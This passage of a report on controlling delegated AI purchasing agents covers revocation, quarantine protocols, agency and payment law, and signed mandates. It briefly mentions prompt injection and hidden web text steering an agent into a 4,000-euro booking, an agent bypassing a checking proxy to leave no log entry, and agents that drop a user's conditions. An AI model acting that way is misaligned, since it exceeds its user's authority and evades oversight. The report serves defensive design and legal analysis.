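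These results show that the software follows its own rules, but everything ran locally, the "actions" were harmless records, and no outside company took part. Zhu and Wang's broader claim, that the protocol never wrongly reports quiescence, therefore depends on a proof and its assumptions. The main assumption is that the list includes every service through which Ana's authority could have an effect. Each service must also be able to find its pending work, enforce a barrier and report truthfully. If a listed service can't do this, the result is "indeterminate". If a service is missing from the list, the verifier gets no warning and the certificate may be false.

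*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Zhu and Wang's assumptions are realistic in the first setting and achievable by contract in the second. A hotel that Ana's agent found five minutes ago belongs to the third, where "indeterminate" will be the usual answer. Reid and colleagues also want a revocation to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task, since a check made only at the start would miss a revocation issued later.

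### Containing a fault that has already spread

In the cases so far, Ana knew she wanted the work to stop, but often she only suspects that something is wrong. Until somebody finds out what happened, quarantine stops new effects from the disputed part of the work, preserves the evidence and lets the rest continue.

Deciding what belongs to the disputed branch is the hard part. *VERA* follows the grants of authority, but bad information can also spread between agents whose authority is valid. If the room finder reports the wrong dates, the agent that books the flight may use them even though the room finder granted it no authority.

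Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, therefore record which agent has read which output. When an alert arrives, their software follows this record forward from the faulty output to everything that used it. Full quarantine pauses the affected agents and holds what they have produced. A more selective method looks for the smallest set of restrictions that keeps the fault from reaching any protected action. The researchers compared both with simpler responses in 54 test runs:

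| Response to the alert | Runs with no faulty protected action afterwards | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty agent's output | 3 of 54 | 100% |
| Cut its future messages to other agents | 12 of 54 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Full quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
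| Selective restrictions | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping only the source usually fails because other agents have already read its output. Emptying the queues wouldn't help much either. In these tests, 76 faulty actions were still preventable when the alert came, and agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't yet run.

Full quarantine is still a reasonable default. It needed fewer than half as many control messages as the selective method, and in ordinary workflows there was no statistically clear difference in how much healthy work the two methods kept. When the fault was spreading quickly, however, the selective method kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

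Both methods depend on up-to-date records. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across up to 63 simulated sites, the central record fell as much as 91 seconds behind. The software correctly reported "indeterminate" while evidence was missing and released nothing it was holding, but faulty actions still occurred after the alert in 21 of 22 runs.

### Agent-ZTA and ordinary suspension

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose restricting one branch of a delegation chain when an agent on it comes under suspicion, even if every credential is still valid. Software outside the language model checks each new request against three sets:

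authority now = authority granted ∩ actions the branch's mode allows ∩ actions current policy allows,

where ∩ means that an action must be in all of them. A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. In jail mode, an agent might be able to read approved diagnostic material but not change anything, publish or delegate. Lifting a restriction can never give an agent more than its original grant, because that grant remains one of the three sets.

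A problem with one agent can put the agents above it in the chain under suspicion, as well as those below it. If a malicious web page corrupts the price checker, the software also reassesses the room finder's work on that branch, but leaves its work for other customers alone. The software denies a request if security information that the policy requires is missing or out of date.

Khan and Syed evaluate the design with six decisions worked out by hand from its rules. In one, an agent near the top of the chain comes under suspicion, and an agent below it keeps permission to read but loses permission to write. These examples clarify the rules, but they provide no evidence about speed, false alarms or attacks. The design doesn't stop work in progress or undo completed actions. It would refuse the room finder's next request but wouldn't recall the one already in the hotel's queue.

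Ordinary suspension is cruder still, because the bit in a status list applies to the whole credential. If one mandate covers both Ana's flight and her hotel, suspending it over the hotel also blocks the flight. Separate mandates avoid this, but a hotel that has already checked a mandate may not check the list again. Suspension does work with standard formats and with hotels that know nothing about Ana's agents. Agent-ZTA and Airlock, by contrast, need every protected action to pass through software that enforces their decisions.

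### Proposed rules for quarantine

No standard sets rules for quarantining part of a delegation graph. The following rules are a proposal, not established practice.

- The quarantine freezes new grants, payments, bookings and transfers of personal data by the disputed agent and by agents that depend on its authority or output. Services hold messages they haven't yet acted on but don't delete them.
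- Other branches continue. On the disputed branch, agents may still read the data they need for the investigation, and another agent may cancel a booking or extend a free hold.
- Each party keeps the grants, offers, mandates, messages and receipts it has, along with a signed record of who imposed the quarantine, when and why.
- Ana may quarantine any branch under her authority. An agent may freeze grants that it made, and may request a short hold on the disputed agent's other work for her. Anyone else can only send her a report.
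- Ana may lift any of these restrictions, and an agent may lift one that it imposed. The disputed agent may not lift any. A short hold that nobody confirms lapses.
- Completed actions stand until somebody reverses them through a refund, a cancellation or a court.

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), also only a proposal, offers a possible way to announce such decisions. Its version 0.1 draft includes the states "under review", "quarantined" and "sandboxed". A human operator or a monitoring program can set these states, which override what the agent reports about itself. If nobody confirms the alert, the agent returns to normal. A permanent history shows who set each state but deliberately omits the content of the agents' messages, so other parties have to preserve that evidence.

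### Ana disputes the room but still wants the flight

Suppose Ana's travel program has given the hotel booking to the room finder and the flight to a separate flight agent. The room finder books a non-refundable room for 280 euros. Ana believes she allowed only refundable rooms, so she disputes the booking and quarantines the room finder's branch. Under the proposed rules, the work divides like this:

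| Work | State when Ana objects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Room for 280 euros | Confirmed | The booking stands, and the hotel keeps the mandate and its receipt |
| Transfer from the airport to the hotel | In a taxi company's queue | The company holds the request |
| Price checker's search for other rooms | Running | It may finish reading prices but can't pass on Ana's dates |
| Flight for 150 euros | Ready to pay | The flight agent buys it |

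The flight booking can continue because the flight agent received its authority directly from the travel program and chose the flight using dates that Ana supplied. If it had used the room finder's check-in date, it would need to ask Ana to confirm the date before paying. The 280 euros must still count against her 400-euro hotel budget, or the travel program could book a second room while the first is in dispute.

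Ana then reads the signed mandate. If it allows non-refundable rooms, she lifts the quarantine. The taxi company then checks the request again before accepting it, because the price or the mandate may have changed. If the mandate forbids non-refundable rooms, she revokes the room finder's grant and asks the hotel for a refund, using the mandate as evidence.

### False accusations, unfinished purchases and honest hotels

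A rival could accuse the room finder of leaking data just before it books the last room in Lisbon. Even if Ana rejects the accusation an hour later, the room will be gone. The technical designs offer little protection against this, because Airlock's tests assume that the alert correctly identifies the source of the fault, and Agent-ZTA relies on outside systems for accurate security reports. An attacker could also get the room finder flagged without accusing it, by using a web page with obviously malicious instructions. Blocking its security reports would have the same effect under Agent-ZTA's rule for missing information. Khan and Syed acknowledge that this rule can make agents less available.

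The proposed rules limit the damage, because a company outside Ana's delegation graph can only report to her. The travel program could still abuse the short hold, so it should have to sign a reason for each request and lose the right to request holds if Ana repeatedly finds its accusations groundless. Punishing every mistaken accusation would go too far, because it would give agents a reason to keep quiet about real problems.

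Ana could also raise a false dispute to escape a non-refundable booking. Quarantine gives her little reason to try, because it leaves the completed booking in place.

Stopping halfway can be worse for Ana than either finishing or never starting. If the payment provider has taken her 280 euros but the quarantine holds back the hotel's confirmation, she has neither the money nor the room. A service that finds a purchase half finished should complete it or reverse it, whichever is easier to undo later. The travel program or ordinary code should handle any reversal, because the room finder is under suspicion. Some cases have no good solution. If Ana has a non-refundable flight and the quarantine outlasts the hotel's 30-minute hold, she may arrive in Lisbon with nowhere to stay.

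The hotel checked the mandate, found no withdrawal and turned away other guests, so it may have done everything right. Its log and receipt can show that it accepted the booking before any notice arrived, but none of these technical designs determines who bears the loss. A sensible rule would protect the hotel from loss on bookings it accepted before it could have known of the dispute.

That protection should end when a hotel that followed the rules would have received the notice. If it lasted until the hotel installed its barrier, a slow hotel would be better off than a careful one. For a status list, the protection would end when the permitted caching time after publication had passed. With a 15-minute cache, a hotel that accepts a disputed mandate 20 minutes after publication would bear the loss, even if its copy of the list was out of date.

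## When withdrawal binds third parties: agency law and European signed mandates

A hotel's log can show that it confirmed Ana's room 20 minutes after she withdrew her mandate. Whether she has to pay depends on the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which is a summary of case law, not a statute. The relevant rules are in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

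### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose first that Ana uses a human travel agent, Rui. He has actual authority if, when he books, he reasonably believes from what Ana has told him that she wants the booking. He has apparent authority if the hotel reasonably believes he may act for her and that belief comes from something Ana said or did.

Actual and apparent authority can end at different times. If Ana tells Rui on Wednesday to stop, his actual authority ends as soon as he has notice, even if they had agreed that he would have it until Friday. But if Ana once wrote to the hotel that Rui handles her bookings, and nobody has told the hotel otherwise, his apparent authority continues until the hotel can no longer reasonably believe that he has actual authority. If he books a room on Thursday, Ana owes the hotel the price and can try to recover it from Rui, who has a duty to stay within his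 actual authority. This is harsh on Ana, but she chose Rui and could have warned the hotel.

Rui can't create apparent authority just by saying that he works for Ana. For the same reason, it matters who signs an AP2 mandate. If Ana signs with her own credential, the mandate is her own statement, and the hotel can rely on it directly. If the company behind the travel program signs instead, the hotel has only a statement from the agent's side and may have to show that Ana pressed the button.

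Limits that the hotel can't see give Ana little protection. If she tells the agent "nothing non-refundable" but the mandate doesn't include that condition, the hotel can reasonably believe that a non-refundable booking is allowed. The same probably applies to a condition that the agent hides through selective disclosure. A limit that the hotel can read does protect her, because the hotel can't reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it.

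### A withdrawn mandate and an old status list

Now the travel program takes Rui's place, and we treat its operator's knowledge as the agent's. Ana withdraws her mandate at noon. Her wallet provider publishes a new status list at 12:15, and hotels may use a saved copy for 15 minutes. The program books at 12:20.

| Situation | Actual authority | Apparent authority | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
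| Ana told the operator at noon, and the hotel's list dates from 12:10 | Ended | Probably continues | Ana must pay, but has a claim against the operator |
| Ana told the operator at noon, and the hotel's list expired two days ago | Ended | Probably ended | Ana doesn't have to pay |
| Ana told the operator at noon and phoned the hotel at 12:05, but the clerk didn't update the software | Ended | Ended | Ana doesn't have to pay |
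| Ana told only her wallet provider, which didn't tell the operator | Probably continues | Makes little difference | Ana must pay |

These are predictions from general principles, and a court could decide differently. The last row is the most surprising, because a status list informs verifiers, but actual authority ends when the agent has notice, and publishing the withdrawal there doesn't necessarily give it notice. The operator might still have notice if it had reason to know, for instance because the mandate names the list, even if the operator's software never checked it. A wallet should avoid that argument by also sending the withdrawal to the agent's operator.

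The permitted caching time is a sensible measure of how long the hotel's belief stays reasonable. But AP2 doesn't tell hotels to check a list, so a hotel that follows AP2 could argue that it may rely on a mandate until it expires. This is another reason to keep AP2 mandates short-lived.

If a thief signs a new mandate with Ana's stolen key, the thief has no apparent authority, because the hotel's belief in that authority doesn't come from anything Ana said. Ana may still be liable to a hotel that relied on the forgery if she carelessly caused its belief, or if she knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to warn the hotel. She therefore has a legal reason to report a stolen key quickly.

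Ana's hotel is in Lisbon, so US law may not apply, but the rules elsewhere are often similar. Trans-Lex's *Agency by estoppel / apparent authority*, part of a collection of principles for international trade, prevents a principal from denying authority that her own conduct led someone to believe in. Portugal's Civil Code requires the principal to bring a withdrawal to the attention of third parties by suitable means. If she doesn't, she can't rely on the withdrawal against them unless they knew of it. A status list could well be a suitable means if hotels routinely check it, but probably not if few of them do.

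### Why the program is not itself an agent in law

The Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program can't agree to anything in the legal sense, and it has no money to pay damages. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. The Restatement's official commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, and the appeals court took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant in the Amazon case.

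Other laws still let a program conclude a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew of its terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

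The United Nations trade-law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional provision, the other party can't rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user couldn't reasonably have expected the action. This provision would help Ana if hidden text on a hotel's own website caused her agent to book a suite for 4,000 euros. It would help her less if the text was on somebody else's site and the hotel knew nothing about it.

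These rules establish that a contract exists, but they don't supply the rest of agency law. If the program is only Ana's tool, its booking is her own act, and she has no disloyal agent to sue. If the company running the program has agreed to act for her, it can be her agent and owe her duties of loyalty and obedience. Its terms of service may say that it only supplies software. A court would look at the actual relationship as well as that label, but Ana can't know when she signs up whether the company is her agent.

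### Telling the bank

Even if Ana's withdrawal binds the agent and the hotel, it may not protect her bank account. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

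The definition has an exception for anyone to whom the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access. That person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer notifies the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make them. The official commentary uses family members and co-workers as examples. A consumer whose co-worker spends more than they agreed is fully liable for the transfers.

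Suppose Ana has a US account and gave the travel program her debit card details. At noon she tells the program to stop, and at 12:20 it pays for a room. The program's actual authority has ended, but Ana hasn't told the bank, so the payment probably still counts as authorised under the exception. It probably wouldn't if she had phoned the bank at 12:05. A "stop" button that cancels only the agent's task therefore leaves her exposed to liability for later payments. A better one would also notify the bank and give her a record of the notice.

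The regulation doesn't mention AI agents, and it defines a "person" as a human or an organisation. That doesn't necessarily help Ana. If the program is her tool, the bank can say that she started the transfer herself. If the operating company started it, the bank can say that she gave that company access, so she pays for the program's mistakes in either case.

Ana has a better case if an outsider caused the transfer. The commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. A thief who tricks the program into revealing her card details fits that description quite well. Prompt injection is less clear, because the attacker gets the program to pay without obtaining the details.

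Under AP2, Ana signs a limit and her credential provider reads it. If the provider still releases 4,000 euros, she could argue that the signed limit had already notified it that larger payments weren't allowed. This interpretation would be sensible, because the provider could have prevented the loss by comparing the payment with the limit, but the regulation doesn't settle the point.

The rules also differ by type of account. For credit cards, the test under Regulation Z is whether the person who paid had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026, reprinted on Mondaq) explains that an agent that exceeded its instructions arguably still had such authority, though the cardholder can also dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If Ana's employer pays from a business account, the article adds, even an unauthorised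 payment order generally binds the employer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. In the EU, by contrast, a record that someone used Ana's payment method doesn't necessarily prove that she authorised the payment.

### What banks and regulators have said

In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warned that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. It found that federal regulators and most state regulators had neither issued specific guidance nor indicated that any was coming soon. In November, Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for payment disputes, still found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the federal consumer regulator.

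The bankers' association represents the companies that would otherwise pay, but its reading of the exception is plausible. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a bank lawyer, warns instead that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same regulation. Both could be right, since customers would bear ordinary mistakes while banks would face more claims involving fraud. A bank may find it hard to tell which kind of claim it has received. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a conference panel in November discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

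Without waiting for guidance, Wells Fargo updated its online terms in November to tell customers that they are responsible for how their AI agents handle their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Other large banks are trying to keep agents out of customer accounts, and lawyers expect litigation, as Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports. In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

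Under US law, such terms can't waive a consumer's rights under the statute behind Regulation E, so a bank can't use them to make a customer pay for a transfer that the regulation protects her against. The terms matter most where the regulation is unclear, as it often is for AI agents.

### Signatures and wallets in Europe

Visa and Mastercard can confirm that they have registered an agent. Birch (2026) points out in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that this confirmation is not a portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what the principal has authorised. He thinks Europe's identity system could provide that proof.

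Its legal basis is eIDAS, an EU regulation that has applied since July 2016. It covers national electronic identities and "trust services", which include signatures, timestamps and seals (an organisation's equivalent of a signature). A qualified electronic signature, the highest level, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. It requires a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved device that protects the key. A court can't reject a simpler signature merely because it is electronic, but the hotel may have more to prove.

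A qualified timestamp carries a legal presumption that its time is correct and that nobody has changed the data. If Ana's withdrawal and the hotel's confirmation both have one, anyone who disputes which came first has to prove a timestamp wrong. But the timestamps don't show when the withdrawal reached the hotel or the agent, and the outcome can depend on that under both systems of agency law described above.

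Ana may soon have a convenient way to sign. A 2024 revision of eIDAS requires every member state to offer a European Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026, with free qualified signatures for private use. The revision also covers digital proof that one person or company may represent another. Ana could use the wallet to sign a mandate that names her agent's key. The agent couldn't have its own wallet, because wallets are for people and organisations. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that groups working on wallets and payment standards see the wallets as a basis for trust in AI agents. A hotel would still need software that can interpret the mandate's limits.

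Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published proposal for a Regulation* describes a separate proposal, published on 19 November 2025, to create European Business Wallets. Companies and public bodies could use the wallets to identify themselves and exchange data with full legal effect across the EU. Companies could also use them to sign, seal and timestamp documents, and to prove who has the power to represent them. A hotel that receives a booking from an agent of Ana's employer could then check whether the manager who signed the mandate was entitled to do so.

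The Business Wallet is not yet law. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 9 June 2026, when the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *European business wallets* (2026) reported that the governments wanted a final agreement before the end of the year. Even if they reach one, companies will need time to adopt the wallets.

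### Mandato: checking each action against a signed mandate

*Mandato*, published in August 2026, describes a system that applies these European instruments to AI agents. Giovanni Racioppi of the Italian company Hyperlabs designed the system and modeled it on the civil-law contract of mandate, under which one party acts in the name and on behalf of another.

The system is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools. The agent sends each request to the proxy, which checks it against the signed mandate and forwards it only if it passes. A mandate names the principal and the agent, and contains a validity period, delegation rules and a list of grants. Each grant covers one tool and can restrict its inputs, set a total budget and require a human to confirm. The language for these restrictions deliberately allows little more than fixed values, lists and number ranges, so that someone can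 explain every decision afterwards.

Suppose Ana lets her agent book refundable rooms in Lisbon by itself, for at most 400 euros in total, but wants to confirm anything non-refundable:

| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refundable room in Lisbon for 380 euros | Permit |
| Non-refundable room in Lisbon for 280 euros | Escalate to Ana |
| Refundable room in Porto for 200 euros | Deny |
| Second refundable room in Lisbon for 380 euros | Deny, because the budget is used up |

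No language model takes part in these decisions. If the proxy's information about withdrawals is older than a set limit, it refuses the request.

The proxy logs every decision, along with the mandate version it used and the result of each check. It can replace sensitive values with hashes. Each entry's hash also covers the previous entry, as in a KERI log.

The proxy's operator could still rewrite the whole chain, so an outside service regularly timestamps a summary of the log. The operator then can't alter earlier entries without detection, but could still suppress an entry made since the last timestamp, as the paper acknowledges. More frequent timestamps reduce this risk but cost more.

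The log could help settle whether notice was given, because it records when a withdrawal reached the proxy. It also allows for ratification, in which a principal approves an action afterwards. If the proxy stopped a booking at 430 euros and Ana decides she wants the room, she signs an approval, and the system adds it to the log without changing the recorded refusal.

An agent is guaranteed to go through the proxy only if the tools accept connections from nowhere else. A company can arrange this for its own systems and regular suppliers. But a hotel that Ana's agent found five minutes ago accepts bookings from anyone, so an agent with another route to the internet could bypass the proxy and leave no entry in the proxy's log.

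The legal side is also unsettled, and the paper describes its reading of mandates as a claim that scholars and courts would have to test. A program can't be a party to a contract of mandate, so the signature might be an instruction to a tool or a grant of authority to the operator. The paper also maps the log and the human confirmations onto the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Chargeflow, shopping agents don't fall into the listed high-risk categories, and the rules for those categories apply only from December 2027. For Ana's booking, the log's value as evidence is a better reason to keep it than the Act.

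The paper reports no test results, only an evaluation plan for a system still under construction. Some of the targets are demanding. For requests that need no confirmation, the delay should be at most 5% of the tool's usual running time in 95% of cases. The log should contain every request that reached a tool, even after crashes. Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm requests and how often they give up, which may matter more than the proxy's speed.

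### A valid mandate and a bad choice

Neither keeping a perfect log nor quickly withdrawing the mandate helps if the agent had authority and used it badly. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives the example of a family holiday with a budget of 5,000 dollars. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

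Wagman sums up the problem as "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." She wants mandates to include priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for asking the user. She also wants rules, settled in advance, on who bears the loss. She lists five candidates, and each could be at fault for Ana's room above the nightclub:

| Candidate | When the loss might be theirs |
|---|---|
| Ana | She never said that she wanted a quiet room |
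| The agent's provider | Its model ignored the word "quiet" |
| The hotel | Its own agent described the room as quiet |
| The booking platform | It ranked the room first because the hotel had paid |
| The payment provider | It paid despite a condition that it could have checked |

Between Ana and an honest hotel, ordinary contract law gives a fairly clear answer. The booking stands because the agent had authority. Wagman's claim that no rule decides among these parties today is therefore somewhat too strong. It remains open whether Ana can recover the money from the agent's provider or another company. She could rely on contract or consumer law, but she would have to prove what went wrong inside a system she can't inspect.

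Wagman suggests placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. She models this on the payment industry's change to chip cards, when the party that hadn't adopted the chip became liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards. The comparison supports setting the rules in advance, but chip cards were an easier case because anyone can check whether a shop had a chip reader. Deciding whether an AI model should have understood that "quiet" excludes a room above a nightclub takes judgement, and Bhatia and Neuman's objection applies because only Ana knows the full standard.

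A workable rule could therefore start with conditions that software can check. If Ana's instructions contain the words "refundable only" and the provider's program leaves them out of the mandate, the provider should pay, since it could easily have compared the two. For vague wishes, a free cancellation period would probably help Ana more than an inquiry into who was at fault. She should bear some of the remaining risk, or she would have no reason to say clearly what she wants.

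Wagman also calls for a duty of loyalty, because a provider that earns money from merchants has a conflict of interest that the user can't see. Agency law already imposes such a duty. Under the Restatement, an agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with its work for the principal unless it discloses the relevant facts and the principal then consents. A vague sentence about "partners" in the terms of service might not meet that requirement. But the duty applies only if the provider is legally Ana's agent, which gives the provider good reason to deny that it is. Legislation could close this gap by imposing the duty on anyone who offers a program that buys on a consumer's behalf.

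### Tracing the fault through several agents

The mistake may also have happened further down the chain. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a clearing system that decides whether an agent did its job, who was at fault and what should happen to the money. It separates questions that a single "approved" or "failed" would combine, such as whether the agent had authority, whether it met its obligation, who caused a failure and how large the loss was.

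Before the work starts, the parties sign an "obligation object", which turns the request into a task with acceptance criteria. During the work, the system collects evidence such as receipts, tool records and messages passing tasks between agents. Several checkers, some of them ordinary programs and others language models or people, then examine the evidence and together decide which party is at fault. Their decision leads to a payment, refund or penalty, which is provisional until conditions such as the end of an appeal period are met.

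In Ana's booking, such records could show where a condition was dropped. Suppose she asked for a refundable room. The travel program passed "refundable, at most 300 euros" to the room finder, which asked the price checker only for "rooms under 300 euros" and then booked the cheapest result. The room finder is at fault because it received the condition and ignored it. If the travel program had left the condition out of its message, the travel program would be at fault instead.

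RAILS grades evidence by reliability, and an agent's report about itself can count for less than a third party's receipt. Its central guarantee is that no significant payment is based on evidence below a minimum grade that the parties set beforehand. This rule is useful, but a checker can still draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, for example about whether a room was "quiet", and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan list several biases of language models that act as judges. Like any mandate, the obligation object also depends on how well someone has translated Ana's wishes into criteria.

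Agency law gives Ana a simpler claim. Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the companies behind the programs are agents in law, Ana can claim from the travel company without finding out which program dropped the condition. The travel company can then use the records to recover the money from the room finder's operator. It makes more sense for the two companies to trace the fault, because they chose to deal with each other and hold the evidence, while Ana may never have heard of the room finder.
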